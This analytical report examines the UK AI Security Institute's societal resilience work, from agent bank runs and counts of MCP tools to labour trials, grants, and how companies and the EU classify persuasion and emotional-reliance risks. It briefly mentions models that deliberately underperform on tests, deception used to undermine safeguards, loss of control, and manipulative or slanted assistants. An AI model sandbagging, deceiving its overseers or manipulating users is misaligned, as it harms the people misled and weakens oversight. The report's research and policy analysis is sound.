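Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers with £1,000 each, and enough cash to pay out 100 of them in a day (all figures here are invented). From time to time a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble, and each customer has a 2% chance of withdrawing their money. If the customers decide separately, about 20 withdraw after each rumour, and almost never more than 35, so the bank is safe.

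Now suppose every customer leaves the decision to an AI agent, and all the agents run on the same model and read the same news. Each agent still withdraws after 2% of rumours, but they all withdraw after the same ones. So after one rumour in 50, all 1,000 agents ask for the money at once and the bank runs out of cash.

A researcher who tested one agent would see it withdraw after 2% of rumours in both cases, and might even rate it well, since its job is to protect its owner's money. The danger comes from the agents acting together, so it can't show up in a test of one agent.

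The bank can fail long before every customer uses an agent. If 82 customers use one and the other 918 decide for themselves, a bad rumour leads all 82 agent users and 18 of the others to withdraw their money. Those 100 withdrawals are all the bank can pay. The bank's safety therefore depends on how many customers use the agent, which can't be found by testing the model.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the institute and Oxford, mentions "agent bank runs" among the possible effects of replacing human decisions with AI ones. Bank runs also happen without AI, but agents could make them more likely or much faster, because agents with similar training tend to act alike, quickly and without human involvement. The risk is greater if they react to one another's withdrawals. Real agents would not all act identically, since their owners would give them different instructions and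 a model can answer the same question differently each time. In another scenario, agents that can browse the web or make phone calls flood government websites or emergency lines meant for humans. Stein acknowledges that such risks are "mostly theoretical" and have not yet materialised.

### What the programme set out to do

When the AI Security Institute made societal resilience a research area in 2025, it said it was unclear how organisations in critical sectors were using AI, how fast adoption would spread and how well British society would cope. It planned to focus on the sectors that affect people's lives most, particularly where people meet AI in ways they can't control or consent to. A patient, for example, has no say in the software a hospital uses.

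The table sets the six large-scale risks on the institute's list against its own research and the outside projects it has funded.

| Risk | The institute's own published research | Example of a project it funded |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread over-reliance on AI | Trials of personal advice, on individuals only | Skills for people who work with computer-controlled machinery |
| Many interacting agents destabilising markets or communications | A count of the tools that agents can use | Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms networks |
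| Unreliable output that harms health or security | No dedicated study on its blog | Oversight of language models in clinics |
| Economic instability from changes in the labour market | A pilot trial with 500 people | Ways for workplaces to counter systemic risks |
| AI embedded in critical national infrastructure | A count of finance tools for agents | AI in high-hazard environments |
| Mass circulation of AI-generated content | No dedicated study on its blog | Disinformation during security incidents |

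The institute planned to use its data, interviews, case studies and field observations to warn policymakers and to develop guidance and other mitigations with experts inside and outside government.

In July 2025 the new team explained its plans further in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*. It would map where people use frontier AI, including uses that their employers haven't approved, and study how harm to individuals could grow into a wider crisis. It also planned to build indicators that track risks over time and to test possible solutions. Some of these would be for regulators and user communities, not just AI companies.

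The team also chose four priorities: over-reliance on AI for critical decisions (such as managing an energy grid), emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. Its criteria included whether it could feasibly track and reduce the harm. Two months earlier, the list had also included jobs and the information people receive. The team now said it was "also interested in monitoring" these.

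This narrowing made the programme more practical but moved it towards harms to individuals. Researchers can study emotional dependence or fraud with ordinary trials and model tests. In early 2026 the institute published a method for measuring how AI models could help with three kinds of complex fraud and cybercrime. The method is useful, but it tests what a model can do for a criminal, which is closer to the institute's older work than to the bank example.

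### Counting the tools that agents can use

The programme's most substantial publication measures adoption indirectly, through the tools that developers make for agents. Most agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Developers write small programs called MCP servers, which might give an agent access to a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. Many publish their servers openly, so researchers can count them without asking companies for private data.

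The institute first used this method in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its researchers sorted more than 1,000 finance-focused servers into five levels of autonomy. The share of new servers that let agents carry out transactions themselves grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the final month.

In its summary, AISI said people were increasingly entrusting agents with "high-stakes activities such as asset transfers". The data don't quite show this, because the researchers counted the servers that developers had published, some of which may have no users, and did not check whether they worked as described. The institute also limited the report to effects closely tied to what models can do, leaving out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". That excluded much of what the societal resilience programme is supposed to study.

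Stein's paper went much further:

1. Stein gathered 73,338 possible servers, mainly from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. After removing duplicates and anything that wasn't a working definition of a server, 19,388 remained, with 177,436 tools.
2. A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment.
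3. The model also matched each tool to a type of work. An American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people gave a rough score for the stakes.
4. Stein collected monthly download figures for the 3,854 servers that had them, as a stand-in for use.

The share of downloads that were action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (The institute's summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%.) Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Most action tools were for medium-stakes tasks such as running computer systems, but finance had more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would suggest. Servers that could execute payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them were for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible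 to reverse.

The number of payment servers grew about 26-fold, while the number of agent tools of all kinds grew about 35-fold, from around 5,000 to 177,000, in roughly the same period. The comparison is rough because servers and tools are different units, but it suggests that the growth in payment servers was part of a general growth in agent tools.

To check the sorting, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the language model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Stein also finds that agents increasingly work in open settings such as the web, but this finding is less secure because six experts agreed with the model only 72% of the time on whether servers were general-purpose.

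Download counts are a weaker measure of use, because people can install a server without an agent ever using it. The figures also leave out tools that companies build into their own chatbots, and Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures can still give early warning. For example, a Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a similar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

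The institute worked on this project with the Bank of England, and Stein describes tracking payment tools as part of a trial with the government's financial authorities. A regulator of the imaginary bank would need to know how much of the customers' money agents control and how many of those agents run on the same model. Download figures show neither, only that developers are making the tools an agent would need to move the money. An agent bank run would require such tools, but the figures don't measure how likely one is.

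### From one worker's output to the labour market

The institute's work on jobs is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, *AI and the future of work*, with the government's new Future of Work Unit. The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific and gave a randomly chosen group of them access to a language model from early 2025. The participants did tasks based on four activities common to many occupations.

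People with AI scored 25% higher on average, but the difference in how long they took could have been chance. The effect varied by task:

- **Monitoring processes or surroundings:** AI raised quality by 22%.
- **Laying out technical devices and equipment:** AI raised quality by 23%.
- **Organising and planning work:** there was no detectable benefit.
- **Explaining information to others:** AI cut the time by 42% without improving quality.

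The researchers suggest that AI helped little with planning because the task was open-ended. The sample may instead have been too small to detect a benefit, since 500 people split across four tasks left about 125 for each. Automated and human graders also agreed least on the planning task. The researchers call their results preliminary.

Even a precise result wouldn't show what will happen to employment. If AI let every accountant in a firm of ten do 25% more work, the firm could do the same work with eight accountants, or keep all ten and take on more clients. If every firm cut its fees, more people might hire an accountant, and the profession could grow. A trial of individual accountants would find the same 25% gain in each case. The institute says it can't tell whether gains on single activities would add up to large gains for a whole occupation. It plans to test more activities and to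 study how AI agents do the same tasks with little human help. The agent tests would give more direct evidence of whether AI replaces workers or assists them.

### The systemic safety grants

The institute has also paid other people to study society-wide risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers offered up to £8.5 million for this work, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The institute opened applications that October and announced the winners in April 2025 in *Strengthening AI resilience*. More than 300 groups applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20.

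Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million, less than half of what ministers had announced. The institute had called it phase one, and the rest may have been for later phases. The institute's separate Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, also covers the societal resilience team's four priorities. Both sums are small next to the £27 million that the institute and its partners had put together by February 2026 for research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

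Several of the grants fund research on interactions that tests of a single model miss. A University of Edinburgh team is studying how AI agents compete and cooperate in games, and researchers at King's College London are evaluating how groups of agents cooperate. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. Other projects examine AI in judicial decisions, the privacy risks of smart wearable devices, and synthetic data for training self-driving vehicles.

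The institute said the projects would produce "crucial insights" over the next 12 months, or by April 2026, but its blog had reported no findings from them by late October. The researchers may well have published their own papers, but the institute has not brought the results together, so it's hard to tell what the £4 million produced.

### Why there are fewer results than for human influence

The institute's experiments on influence have estimated how far an AI can change people's opinions, raise donations or encourage attachment. The societal resilience programme has a much shorter record. Its main results are the tool counts and the 500-person pilot.

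The programme is newer, and its subject is harder to study. Researchers can randomly give 250 people a chatbot and withhold it from another 250, but Britain has only one labour market and one financial system. They could compare firms that adopt AI early with firms that adopt it late, but these groups may already differ. If call centres that were already planning job cuts buy AI first, it will look as though AI caused the cuts. Simulated markets might provide better evidence, by letting researchers compare agents that all run on one model with agents that run on several. This would directly test the mechanism in the bank example, but it wouldn't show how many real customers use agents.

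The difficulty of the research explains only some of the gaps. In May 2025 the institute promised interviews, case studies and field observations, which don't need a control group, but it appears to have published none on how organisations use AI. It also has no published study of over-reliance on AI in critical services, although that was one of the team's four priorities. The team may have done some of this work privately, because its job includes giving risk assessments to the government.

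Work on mitigations is further behind, partly because the institute said it would identify them once it understood the risks. The closest thing to a mitigation so far is Stein's monitoring method, which regulators could use to watch for new payment tools before many people have them.

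## Do persuasion and emotional reliance count as frontier security risks?

The AI Security Institute studies both how AI influences people and how it helps hackers, but the harms are quite different. An attacker who uses AI to shut down a hospital's computers does visible damage the same day, while a voter persuaded by a chatbot to change their mind about immigration may not have been harmed at all. The classification still matters because AI companies test for the risks they call severe before they release a model, and the results can delay the release. By the institute's own criteria, there is a reasonable case for counting political persuasion as a security risk but only a weak one for emotional reliance. The case for society-wide effects is good in principle, but there is little evidence for it so far.

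### The institute's criteria

In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute names three factors that it considers when choosing what to study:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security
- whether the most advanced AI capabilities make the risk particularly worse
- whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver the solutions

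The institute does not require a risk to satisfy all three criteria, and it words the first inconsistently. Later in the agenda, it describes its risk areas as those that could cause severe and widespread harm "and pose threats to national security", where the first criterion has "or". Under the "or" wording, a mental-health problem affecting millions of people could qualify without the link to national security that "and" would require. The "or" wording fits the institute's actual programme better, since it includes over-reliance on AI and changes in the labour market.

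"Could cause" is a weak test, because people can imagine almost any technology leading to disaster. In October 2024, UK AISI set itself a stricter standard. It wrote that evaluations should follow specific pathways to harm and that it aimed to define in advance which results would cross a threshold. The verdicts in the table are based on that standard.

| Criterion | Political persuasion | Emotional reliance | Society-wide effects |
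|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and widespread harm, or a threat to national security | Plausible, mainly through assistants that people already use | Possibly severe for a few; no demonstrated link to national security | Potentially very severe, but mostly theoretical |
| Made worse by the most advanced capabilities | Partly | Barely | Partly, through AI agents |
| Solutions best delivered by a government research body | Measurement yes, remedies mostly no | Mostly no | Yes |

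### Severe harm or a threat to national security

A foreign government that could shift British opinion before an election would threaten national security in any ordinary sense. Few people would start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot, so the influence that could decide a close vote would come through an assistant that millions already consult. Its owner could slant its answers, a government could press the owner to do so, or an intruder could change its instructions. The institute's trials did not measure how much slanted answers in everyday use would change people's views, so the evidence for this pathway is indirect, though the pathway is specific enough to test.

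Emotional reliance on AI is common, with about 4% of British adults using it for support or company every day. Some reported harms, such as suicide and psychosis, are extremely severe, but the evidence does not show that severe harm is widespread. Kirk's month-long trial found no difference in emotional health between people who used warm chatbots and those who used cold ones, and nobody has established how often chatbots cause the rare, severe cases.

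In its agenda, the institute describes emotional bonds with AI as leaving people vulnerable to manipulation, which suggests how reliance could become a security risk. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, having every chatbot argue for the same policy, and comparing how far opinions moved. The institute does not seem to have published such a trial, so the security case for studying reliance depends on an assumption that attached users are easier to manipulate. That is plausible, but people in Kirk's trial enjoyed their warm chatbots less over time, which might make them harder to persuade.

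Society-wide effects could be the most severe. Stein set out a scenario in which a run on several banks by customers' AI agents could harm millions of people within hours, including people who had never used AI. He acknowledged that such risks had not yet materialised.

### The most advanced capabilities

The second criterion separates influence from cyber-attacks most clearly. An older or smaller model may be unable to complete a difficult attack, but it can still persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in training computation adds 1.59 points to a model's effect on opinion. At that rate, a model trained with a hundredth of the frontier model's computation would move opinion by 10.6 − (2 × 1.59) = 7.4 points, about 70% of the frontier model's 10.6.

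Frontier capability still matters somewhat. In 2026 the newest models beat champion debaters, and nobody has shown that a small model could do the same. But their lead came largely from writing quickly and at length, which cheaper models can also do. Voice and video may give the most advanced models a larger advantage. The institute plans to study persuasion by systems that combine text with other media, and the results could strengthen the case for treating persuasion as a frontier risk.

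Emotional reliance barely meets this criterion. The chatbots in Kirk's trial ran on a version of Llama that anyone could download, and attachment depended mainly on the chatbots' manner and the topic of conversation. Newer models score higher for friendliness, but this probably reflects companies' training choices more than greater capability.

The case for counting agents as a frontier security risk is stronger. Customers will hand their savings to an agent only if it is competent enough to manage them, so better models make the bank-run scenario more likely. The danger also depends on how many customers choose the same model, which depends more on markets than on capability.

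### What a government research body can do

On the third criterion, solutions, the institute has a better case for measuring influence than for reducing it. UK AISI argues that outside testers have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. This matters particularly for influence, because a company that makes chatbots has little commercial reason to publish evidence that users grow attached to its product while enjoying it less. A government body can also share results with the people who protect elections.

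But universities have run several of the best trials of this kind, and the institute's 2024 method for choosing topics included avoiding work that others were already doing. Most remedies for political persuasion are also outside the institute's control, since companies write the rules for their products and Parliament writes election law.

The most useful evidence on emotional reliance is in companies' records and among people who are already unwell. A regulator that can compel companies to hand over data, or a health research body that can supervise vulnerable patients, would be better placed than the institute to collect it. The institute could still contribute the steering method from Kirk's trial.

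Society-wide effects fit this criterion best. A bank can see its own customers but not how many of its rivals' customers use the same agent, and an AI company has little reason to study the stability of the whole financial system. A public body working with the Bank of England can combine the information.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

AI companies set their own criteria for severe risks, and they disagree about manipulation. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of dangerous capability: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. By April 2025, its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed the persuasion category from the framework that month.

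The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
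- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent or repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these conditions but did not say which ones it failed. Persuasion arguably meets "net new", because in 2021 no campaign could hold thousands of simultaneous conversations, each as persuasive as a champion debater's. The last condition is harder to judge, because most changes of opinion fade within months but the result of an election stands for years.

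Persuasion most clearly fails OpenAI's severity test, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A foreign government could swing a national election without directly causing any of these. Persuasion is therefore excluded more because of how OpenAI defines harm than because of evidence about what chatbots can do. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the gravest dangers get enough attention, which is a defensible way for a company to decide when to stop a launch. A government has less reason to adopt the same definition, because it has to protect elections as well as lives.

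The company proposed to handle persuasion in other ways, including banning the use of its products for political campaigning, investigating misuse, and supporting laws to help people identify where AI-generated content came from. An unnamed AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion and that testing for it before release was difficult. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told the magazine that downgrading the risk was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive.

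Terms of service can stop a customer from running a propaganda campaign if the company catches them, but they don't stop an assistant's owner from slanting it, which is more dangerous. Labels that disclose the use of AI may not help much either, since disclosure made no detectable difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, its label for risks that it studies but does not yet track. This complaint is fair, since OpenAI included other risks that did not meet its conditions for tracking, such as nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform on tests. He also objected to a general approach of defending only against dangers that someone can describe in detail. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a tester who cannot describe a danger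 doesn't know what to test for.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's duties under EU and Californian law, has since brought persuasion back. It lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks and gives election interference as an example. The framework sets three risk tiers for the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is a sensible way to catch influence campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts, but it finds them only after they have started.

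That document also defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. At a hypothetical rate of one serious crisis per 10,000 daily users, emotional reliance would cause 10,000 crises among 100 million users, but each would be a separate incident far below either threshold. The word "including" allows OpenAI to count other harms, but a company that looked mainly for large incidents could easily miss harm spread across many separate ones.

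### Google's threshold and the EU's list

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level in September 2025. Google uses this term for an ability that could create a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. Under the April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and is likely enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

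Current models may be close to meeting the first half of this definition. They change beliefs substantially in typed conversations and increase petition signatures and donations, though neither a petition nor a £1 bonus is a high-stakes context. The evidence for the second half is much weaker. Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, so the relevant comparison is with human campaigners and ordinary advertising.

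Google also calls this level exploratory. It recommends protecting a model that reaches this level against theft as strongly as one that could greatly assist cyber-attacks. But it argues against stronger protection because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. This reasoning is sound for opinions, which rival campaigns can change back, but weaker for an election, because a defence mounted after the vote is too late.

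In April Google also introduced a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. It applies the tier to weapons and to the risk of AI undermining human control, but not yet to manipulation. Manipulation seems to fit the tier better than those risks do, since the evidence on persuasion points to moderate harm more than to catastrophe. Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its analysis develops.

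In the European Union, companies cannot freely choose whether to address manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's legal obligations. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. They must then reduce each risk to an acceptable level. The obligations apply to the most advanced models on the EU market. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3 and one of Anthropic's Claude 4 models as examples. Anthropic therefore has to address manipulation in Europe, whatever its own policy includes.

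Beyond those four, the Code requires developers to consider risks to public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being, including harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A company could reasonably assess emotional reliance as a risk to public health, or bias as a risk to fundamental rights. But it has more discretion over these than over manipulation, because it must first decide whether they are systemic risks of its model.

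### What the label changes before a release

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra shows how much difference a tracked category can make. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber-attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test it before release. (The article also lists harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas, although OpenAI had removed it 16 months earlier.) On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification, which required stronger safeguards.

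If Astra had instead been extraordinarily persuasive, the same framework would have required none of this. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, security and safeguards during training.

Google's rules would require more if a model reached the manipulation level. The company would have to build safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) and have an internal body approve the case before releasing the model to the public.

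It is hard to decide when a model has reached that level. OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber-attacks describes things testers can observe, such as a model finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploiting them without human help, but persuasion comes in degrees. One possible threshold is being more persuasive than the best humans. The leading models have already passed it in typed conversations, where they moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 9.7 for coached champion debaters. Another is being twice as persuasive as those debaters, which would mean 19.4 points, and the models in that study fell well short. Neither threshold shows whether severe harm would follow, because that depends on how many people talk to the model and who controls it.

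A better threshold might combine the effect measured in the laboratory with the number of users. A company could require a full review of any assistant that more than a tenth of a country's voters consult, and a lighter one for a model that only programmers use. This would fit the evidence that reach is the main constraint on persuasion.

Another weakness in Google's rules is that the company, when judging whether a release would add to the risk, can consider whether rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards. Models from four companies beat the human experts in the 2026 study of persuasion, so each company could argue that its own model adds little risk, and each might be right. But if all of them relied on this argument, none would need strong safeguards. An independent body can help by testing the models together and reporting on their combined risk.

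Trials with people also take several weeks, while OpenAI has written that it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. Companies can still run human trials if they choose to. In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, researchers measured people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to material without AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions. They then measured attitudes again and looked at what people did. This design lets researchers estimate both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it does so. The second estimate is particularly useful for judging an ordinary assistant, since most people will use one that hasn't been instructed to manipulate them.

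### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

British rules on chatbots come from a different branch of government. The main law is the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. According to Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, it requires services, including those where users post and share content, to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Woodhouse expects the Act to be fully implemented by mid-2027.

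A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit this model well, because there is only one user and software writes the replies. An app where people publish characters for others to talk to probably fits better. Almudena Lara, Ofcom's policy director for child safety, said that changes including the rise of companion chatbots had produced "a paradigm shift that is not fully encompassed within the act", according to Biometric Update's *UK online safety debate turns to who enforces age restrictions*.

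Emotional reliance is hard to address with a law about content, even where the law applies. Ofcom can count how often children see a video that promotes self-harm, but a chatbot could make someone dependent through a month of friendly, lawful messages. Progress has also been slow on the harms the Act was written to address. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told witnesses that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child-safety duties took effect, according to the transcript of *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

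In September 2026 Lisa Nandy, the secretary of state responsible, said a ban on social media for children should take effect in spring 2027. She also promised a broader online safety package within twelve months that could cover more products and services, according to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026).

Arabella Skinner, who directs the campaign group Health Professionals for Safer Screens, argued at the event where Lara spoke that laws should target the design of products, not particular platforms. For companion chatbots, that would mean regulating features such as simulated emotion, flattery and memory. Kirk's trial suggests that banning memory would do little to reduce attachment, while banning relationship-seeking behaviour would do more. The trial covered only adults, so Ofcom would need similar evidence about teenagers before relying on it. Informing such rules is a good use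 of the institute's research, even though emotional reliance fits its security criteria poorly.

### The arguments over the institute's remit

Gausen makes the best-known case for treating influence as a security matter, arguing that it is urgent and underlies other threats. The reported harms are a good reason to do research soon, even though their causes are still unclear. The argument that influence underlies other threats is convincing for deception. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument, since its research categories include social engineering as part of long autonomous attacks, and deception as a way for a model to undermine safeguards.

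But this argument supports a narrower programme than the institute's. An attacker who wants a password has to fool one employee, which may take different skills from swaying an electorate. In the institute's petition experiments, the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that got people to act. If influence matters mainly as a step in other attacks, the institute should test whether AI can get staff to break rules, and it would have little reason to study loneliness or voting. To justify its wider programme, the institute also has to argue that mass persuasion is dangerous in itself.

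Another objection is that laws covering only models above a certain amount of training computation would miss some persuasive models. Persuasiveness depends heavily on post-training, and a small open model with a good reward model can match a much larger one. The EU's safety chapter covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), and OpenAI points out that its legal duties depend on computing thresholds while its own framework does not.

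Limits on the largest models would still cover the most important case, which is a popular assistant whose owner already has the audience that a propagandist with a small model would have to find. The more serious gap is in updates to models that companies have already released. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, for example, made it much more persuasive without, as far as outsiders know, making it larger. Google checks for meaningful new capabilities after each round of post-training, partly by looking at a model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. An update that made an assistant much more persuasive but no better at mathematics or programming could pass that check. Adding a short persuasion test after every major update would close the gap with fairly little effort, provided somebody had confirmed with real people that the test ranked models correctly.

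Others think these harms belong to online-safety, consumer and election law, and that a security body should leave them alone. OpenAI wrote that many persuasion problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. This view is probably right about who should act, but it is less convincing about who should do the research, because a regulator can't write a sensible rule about chatbot warmth or political persuasion without knowing how they affect people. Ofcom's difficulties with the existing Act suggest that it will need help. The institute can supply evidence without enforcing the rules, as it already does for cyber-attacks, which the police investigate.

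Critics of the 2025 renaming worry about the opposite problem, that a security label excludes harms that have no attacker, such as bias. The usual reply is that a small organisation has to choose and that other parts of government deal with bias. This is reasonable for much of the work the institute gave up. Discrimination in career advice is unfair and can cost people money, but it is hard to present as a threat to the nation.

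The case for excluding bias from security research is much weaker when the bias is political. If the most dangerous form of persuasion is a popular assistant that quietly slants its answers, a test for slanted answers is a security tool. The institute could adapt its abandoned career test by asking an assistant the same question about tax or immigration, once as a Labour voter and once as a Conservative voter. It could also compare how the assistant describes each party's record. This would not change the institute's remit, because its agenda already includes subtle manipulation "for commercial or political ends".

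A government body that scored chatbots for political balance would have to decide what balance is, and its critics would accuse it of censorship with some justification. Peter Kyle's promise that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech was partly a promise to stay out of that argument. The institute could avoid most of the problem by asking each major assistant the same few hundred political questions every week and publishing any sudden shift in the answers. A shift would not prove interference, since an ordinary update could cause one, but the company would have to explain it.
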